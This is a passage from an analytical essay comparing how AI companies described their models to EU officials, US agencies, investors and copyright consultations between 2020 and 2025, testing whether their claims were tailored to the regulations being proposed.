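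| 2021 | Google | Testing improves its search engine | More than 464,000 experiments in a year | Measurement |
| 2023 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | AI is revolutionising business | None | Nothing |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Risks grow as models become more capable | None | Nothing |
| 2023 | Anthropic | New abilities tend to emerge in larger models | None | Nothing |
| 2023 | Anthropic | Tests written by a model measure what they should | 90–100% agreement | Measurement |
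| 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet is better at supporting biological weapons development | Its own system card | Measurement |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | An essay by its chief executive | Authority |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier models will advance dramatically in two to four years | The *International AI Safety Report* | Authority |
| 2025 | OpenAI | The cost of a given level of ability falls tenfold a year | Prices of two of its models | Measurement |
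| 2025 | OpenAI | AI now matches people on new tests within a year or two | No tests named | Nothing |

The first claim comes from a passage of Google's evidence quoted in the Commons committee's report, so Google may have given figures elsewhere. An unsupported claim can also be true. Hardly anyone would dispute that more capable models can do more harm, and OpenAI may have thought the point too obvious to need a source. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited its own report to support the policies it wanted, but not to support its claim about business.

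All four measurements came from the companies' own work, which was partly unavoidable because nobody else could have counted Google's internal experiments. All four also concerned systems that already existed. For their forecasts, which mattered most to a government planning ahead, the companies either cited an authority or offered no support. The only authority from outside the companies was the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

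A claim with a footnote can still lack support. Anthropic wrote that exercises with the American and British safety institutes had validated its findings about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, but the footnote cites the June 2024 announcement of an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

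## Did the claims follow the rules under discussion?

The rival explanation, regulatory positioning, is that companies described AI in whatever way made the rule they wanted look sensible. They could do this without lying, because several descriptions of the same system can be true. A language model is a product with thousands of harmless uses, a system its makers can't explain, and a possible aid to criminals. A company can stress the harmless uses when a government proposes duties for developers, and the risk of criminal use when a government proposes making the company publish information.

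The changes since 2020 fit the idea that companies' claims followed the rules under discussion. Large companies said that risk depended on how AI was used while the EU was drafting a law to regulate its uses. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about dangerous models while Washington was discussing licences, and OpenAI wrote about China when the White House asked about US dominance in AI. But AI also improved over these years, so the timing alone doesn't show whether companies tailored their claims to the proposed rules or honestly changed their views as the technology advanced.

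A better test is to compare how a company describes the same model to two audiences within a few weeks. If the descriptions differ and each suits what the company wants from that audience, progress in AI can't explain the difference, because there was hardly any in that time. Positioning would be a less likely explanation if the company kept its description after its request changed, or told every audience the same awkward facts.

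### What research on influence can show

Companies try to influence the rules. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the companies' methods into 27 mechanisms in five categories. They checked the list against 25 news articles, applied it by hand to another 75 from Reuters, and found 249 instances across the 100 articles. The most common categories were influence over how people discuss and understand AI, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

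Companies used all three arguments in their 2025 replies to the White House. But a news story can't show that an argument is false or that the company doesn't believe it, and some rules do stifle some innovation. Reporters also cover lobbying unevenly, writing about leaks, lawsuits and large donations but seldom about a technical comment that an agency quietly adopts. Birhane and colleagues, who say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, cite an analysis of 1,000 articles in which journalists quoted corporate figures far more than anyone else. A count based on news stories will therefore probably include many corporate statements.

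Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials consider. Nine described information management, the category closest to choosing a description. Interviews can uncover meetings and pressure that never reach the press. But the experts gave their impressions, and a method that 15 of them mentioned may be the easiest to notice rather than the most effective. Neither study shows what a company would have written if it had wanted a different law.

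### OpenAI's private paper on GPT-3

In September 2022 OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper on the draft AI Act to officials at the European Commission and the Council, which represents the member states. It was private lobbying, not a reply to a consultation. Perrigo (2023) published the paper the following June in a TIME article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, along with other documents the magazine had obtained through freedom of information requests.

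The paper's best-known sentence is "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although OpenAI added that people could use the model's capabilities in high-risk ways. The Council was considering a text that would exempt the maker of a general-purpose system if its instructions ruled out high-risk uses, unless the maker had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. OpenAI pointed out that a maker could then keep its exemption by not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting makers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

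OpenAI was right that the draft rewarded ignorance. But it said it already did much the same as the three practices it proposed, so it was in effect proposing its own practice as the legal standard. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that the company's message was "trust us to self-regulate". That is slightly unfair, because the proposal would have made the three practices conditions of the exemption. However, OpenAI left "reasonable" undefined.

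Members of the European Parliament had proposed classing a system as high-risk if its text could pass for authentic human writing. OpenAI accepted that people might mistake GPT-3's output for human text, as its own research had shown in 2020, but disputed that this should make the system high-risk. It argued that labelling rules were enough and that, with its current safeguards, the output "does not mislead people". One of those safeguards required businesses using GPT-3 to tell their customers about it, which works only if the businesses comply.

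OpenAI agreed that software which makes hiring decisions, or supplies the main input to them, should be high-risk, and said it would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job. But it wanted to keep software that drafts job descriptions off the high-risk list, because a person reviews the draft and the AI is only "an assistant". It also supported a fast procedure for adding newly discovered high-risk uses to the law, which could have brought its own customers under stricter rules.

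Perrigo contrasts the paper with OpenAI's public calls for regulation, such as Sam Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023 in favour of an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. This comparison fails the test because the two statements were eight months apart, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between, and Altman was talking about the most powerful systems while the paper was about GPT-3. OpenAI's spokesperson made part of this defence, telling Perrigo that the Act had "evolved substantially" and that the company had since spoken publicly about advancing capabilities. OpenAI also included a mild version of its public message in the private paper, writing that AI needed oversight "beyond industry alone".

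The white paper predates GPT-4, and OpenAI sent it nine months before endorsing licences in its reply to NTIA. But the Future of Life Institute, which cites Perrigo's article among its sources, dates OpenAI's argument to 2023 and applies it to GPT-4.

A later meeting allows a fairer comparison. On 31 March 2023 OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials. According to the Commission's record, quoted by Perrigo, OpenAI said it could adjust the AI's instructions to make it refuse, for example, to explain how to make dangerous substances. In its GPT-4 system card, published that month, OpenAI had warned that its safeguards were limited and sometimes brittle. If OpenAI didn't repeat that warning to the officials, this was positioning. But the record is an official's summary, which may have left the warning out.

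The Parliament dropped the proposal on human-sounding text, and lawmakers added an exemption much like the one OpenAI wanted for systems that only help people decide. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose systems, so these changes don't prove that the paper influenced lawmakers.

### What investors heard

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must describe the main risks to their business in an annual report, the 10-K, which they file with the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They can face lawsuits or criminal charges if the report is misleading. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports, covering 2020 to 2024 and over 7,000 companies, for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "AGI". They checked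 a random 385 of their 110,000 matches by hand and found only two that were not about AI.

The share of companies naming AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Nearly all of the increase came after 2022, when the share was about 6%, based on the sevenfold rise the researchers report from that year. In the 2024 reports, 26% of companies named AI as a risk without mentioning it in their business description.

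Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues coded 444 sentences from the 2024 reports of 50 companies to find out which risks the companies had in mind. They chose the ten largest listed technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 at random from those that had just begun to name AI as a risk but did not mention AI in their business section. Two researchers independently labelled each sentence as legal, competitive, reputational or societal, then discussed the sentences on which they differed. Their initial agreement ranged from 82% to 95.5%, depending on the category.

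Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often. They also often mentioned cyberattacks and fraud, but the researchers found no mention of dangerous AI capabilities, jobs lost to AI or AI's environmental harms. The large technology companies tended to attribute societal risks to other people's misuse or faulty data, and seldom to their own systems.

Two of the ten companies told governments, within months of filing their annual reports, about dangers that the coders did not find in those reports. Google's parent, Alphabet, filed its report in early February 2025, and in March Google asked the White House for the capacity to test frontier models for biological and other weapons threats. Microsoft told NTIA in March 2024 that some models might become able to help create such weapons, and filed its annual report that July.

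Much of this is because the SEC asks what could hurt the company, while NTIA asked what could hurt the public. A model that helped someone commit mass murder would presumably hurt its maker's share price too, but a lawyer might consider this too unlikely to matter to investors. Lawyers drafting these reports also have conflicting incentives. Warning investors about a risk makes it harder for them to sue later, but a specific admission about a product could help someone else's lawsuit. Vague wording avoids both problems, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a lot of it. They may also have missed warnings that used none of their search terms.

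On some subjects, companies told investors and governments much the same thing. They warned both that AI rules could cost them money. Meta told investors that it "may not have insight into, or control over" how third parties use AI, and software suppliers had used a similar argument against duties under the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic, which said the most to governments about dangerous models, were not publicly listed at the time and so had no 10-K to compare.

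### A learner or a tool

Copyright law gives AI companies a reason to describe a model in two ways. If a model learns as a person does, training it on a novel resembles reading the novel, which copyright doesn't forbid. If a model is a tool, like a camera, its user is arguably the author of the result, and arguably to blame if the result copies someone else's work.

The U.S. Copyright Office asked for views on AI in 2023. Its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* quotes many of the replies, and The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data* summarises several. The table sets the wording of these replies beside what OpenAI told the Lords inquiry on language models in December 2023 and what Google (2025) told a committee of MPs in April 2025.

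| Company and reader | Like a person | Like a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, to the Copyright Office, 2023 | The process is "similar to human learning" | A tool like a printing press, camera or computer |
| OpenAI, to the Copyright Office, 2023 | Learns what a cup is much as a child does | Abstracts facts about images, with no internal database of them |
| Google, to the Copyright Office, 2023 | None in the quoted passage | Models "mathematically how language works" |
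| Anthropic, to the Copyright Office, 2023 | None in the quoted passage | Analyses "statistical relationships between words and concepts" |
| OpenAI, to the Lords, 2023 | Models "learn patterns and concepts" | "AI tools" |
| Google, to MPs, 2025 | Learns "in much the same way as people do" | Generates "a statistical estimation" of a good answer |

Meta and Google each described models as both like and unlike people in a single document. In Google's letter, the paragraph that mentions statistical estimation comes almost directly after the one that compares models with people. The comparison with people makes the training look innocent, and stressing the differences does the same for the output.

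This isn't necessarily a contradiction. Engineers have spoken of "machine learning" since the 1950s, and a spam filter is a tool that learns from examples. Meta argued, as quoted in Locus' *AI News* (2023), that extracting facts from a work is lawful whether a person or a technological process does it. That argument doesn't require the two to work alike. But Google made a stronger claim, writing that models learn in much the same way as people. Nobody was in a good position to claim that, since Anthropic had told NTIA less than two years earlier that making models interpretable remained an unsolved problem.

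The U.S. Copyright Office rejected the comparison with human learning. It noted that wanting to learn does not entitle a student to copy every book in a library. It added that people retain imperfect impressions of what they read, while training involves making perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed.

The Office also rejected the argument that training is always "non-expressive", meaning that it uses only the facts and patterns in a work, not the author's way of putting things. It pointed out that language models absorb how writers choose and arrange words across whole documents. Its evidence included research from March 2025 in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found mechanisms inside a model that seemed to plan rhymes. In 2023 Anthropic had called the analysis of works in training "unrelated to any expressive purpose". The research came about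 17 months later, so it doesn't show that Anthropic knew better when it replied.

Even so, the Office concluded that training a general model on large and varied data "will often be transformative", which counts in favour of fair use. The companies could have reached much of their legal conclusion without comparing models to people.

Google also told MPs that "there are no copies of the training content in the model itself". According to The Decoder, OpenAI said more carefully in 2023 that models very rarely memorise copyrighted material. The U.S. Copyright Office describes an image model that, given only the name Ann Graham Lotz, produced a nearly identical copy of a portrait from its training data. The prompt did not contain the picture, so the model must have held it in some form. This example contradicts Google's claim if that claim covers all generative models, but it is compatible with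 OpenAI's.

These replies are not enough to tell whether companies described a model as a learner in copyright consultations and as a tool in liability consultations. The European Commission's consultation on AI liability closed in January 2022, nearly two years before the American copyright replies and before ChatGPT existed. Comparing the two sets of replies would repeat the mistake of comparing a paper about GPT-3 with testimony about its successors.

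In the British government's copyright consultation, which closed in February 2025, companies tailored the benefits they promised to suit the reader. The consultation offered four options, from no change to a broad exception for data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text and images. According to the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, a significant but smaller number of replies came from the technology sector. Tech Monitor reports that MPs asked OpenAI and Google for their replies after both companies chose not to give evidence in person.

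OpenAI supported the broad exception in its summary, *Response to UK copyright consultation*. In the full reply, *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Response* (2025), it told the British government that Britain had a rare chance to become "the AI capital of Europe". About two weeks later, OpenAI told the White House that America might lose the AI race to China without fair use. OpenAI wanted freedom to train on published work in both countries, and it could give both governments the same account of how training works while appealing to a different national ambition in each.

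### What eight companies signed together

The White House request of March 2025 allows a much closer comparison, because companies and their coalition answered the same question within days of each other. The coalition, AI Progress (2025), replied eight days after Anthropic and one day after OpenAI. Its members include both companies, as well as Amazon, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney and Microsoft.

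AI Progress asked the government to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use. It opposed a statutory licensing system, in which developers would pay royalties under terms set by law, because it would have to handle billions of works, some of them anonymous or unclaimed. It also wanted to prohibit governments from forcing companies to disclose or provide access to intellectual property "such as source code, algorithms, and datasets".

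That last request may conflict with what Anthropic wrote under its own name. Anthropic wanted the government to test models, and had told NTIA in 2023 that outside auditors needed enough access to retrain them. If a model's weights count as intellectual property, the coalition's prohibition could prevent the government from requiring that access. The phrase "such as" leaves that possibility open. Anthropic may have read the clause as covering only copyright disputes and trade secrets, but the clause doesn't include that limit.

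The two documents also give very different impressions of what worried Anthropic. In its own reply, Anthropic wrote about biological weapons and the theft of models but did not mention copyright. The coalition wrote about copyright, and the only misuse of AI it warned about was that revealing training data might help "bad actors" exploit the models. Members may have left copyright to a group that exists to discuss it. But membership did not oblige Anthropic to keep quiet about it, since OpenAI and Google also argued for training on copyrighted work in their own replies, as Tech Monitor reports.

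Although the coalition AI Progress sometimes made more extreme claims than its members, it was more cautious than OpenAI about China. OpenAI claimed that losing fair use could end the race with China. AI Progress wrote only that China was considering copyright laws that favour developers, and that Singapore and Japan had already taken steps to create such laws.

The coalition was also more careful with the word "learning", which it put in quotation marks and defined as deriving "patterns, structures, and relationships" from a large body of content. Less than three weeks later, one of its members, Google, told British MPs that models learn in much the same way as people. No new research explains the difference. The coalition may have needed wording that all its members' lawyers could accept during American lawsuits, while Google was writing a short letter to politicians.

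One passage shows how a company's view can become an industry's. In 2023 Meta told the U.S. Copyright Office that models use training data to develop "an entirely new and innovative service", in a sentence the Office quotes in a footnote. AI Progress, a coalition of eight companies, repeated about 40 consecutive words of that sentence in 2025. A researcher who counted the documents separately would record the argument once from Meta and once from the coalition, although either Meta wrote both passages or the coalition copied Meta's.

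### Silence, sincerity and convenience

Company lawyers usually answer only the question put to them, which can explain many omissions. The absence of weapons from Alphabet's annual report and of a copyright argument from Anthropic's reply is therefore weak evidence of positioning. But this habit explains much less of what a company volunteers. The MPs' questions that Google quotes in its letter were about technical controls for creators and about transparency, and neither topic called for a comparison between models and people. The habit therefore doesn't explain the replies that describe models as both learners and tools. Nor do differences in the questions asked, because both descriptions appear in the same document.

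Anthropic and its coalition both made positive requests about access to models, but their requests differed. The conflict was between their policies, not their descriptions of AI.

A company may also sincerely believe a claim that suits it, and this is harder to rule out. Since 2017, Google has argued on security grounds against disclosing first algorithms in general, then its search rankings, and in 2025 training data. In the letter to MPs, Google warned of "major risks" and said disclosure could help bad actors attack a model. The danger is plausible, because someone who knows which websites a company trains on could plant harmful text there. But Google gave no example of such an attack, and three weeks earlier it had told the White House that policymakers had paid disproportionate attention to AI's risks.

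Both statements could be true, and Google may believe both. But each time, how much importance it gave to risk suited what it was asking for, which was less regulation in America and less disclosure in Britain. An official can't tell from the letters whether the belief or the interest came first, but can ask Google for evidence of the attacks it warned about.

The clearest evidence against positioning comes from OpenAI in 2023. In December, OpenAI repeated to the Lords, almost word for word, the warning about malicious actors and misaligned models that it had given NTIA in June. It had supported licences in June, but in December it did not mention them and instead asked for better ways to measure risk and for independent experts to test systems. It also praised the British government's new AI Safety Institute. The Lords had asked directly about catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could hardly have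 avoided the subject, but it could have chosen milder words to match its milder request.
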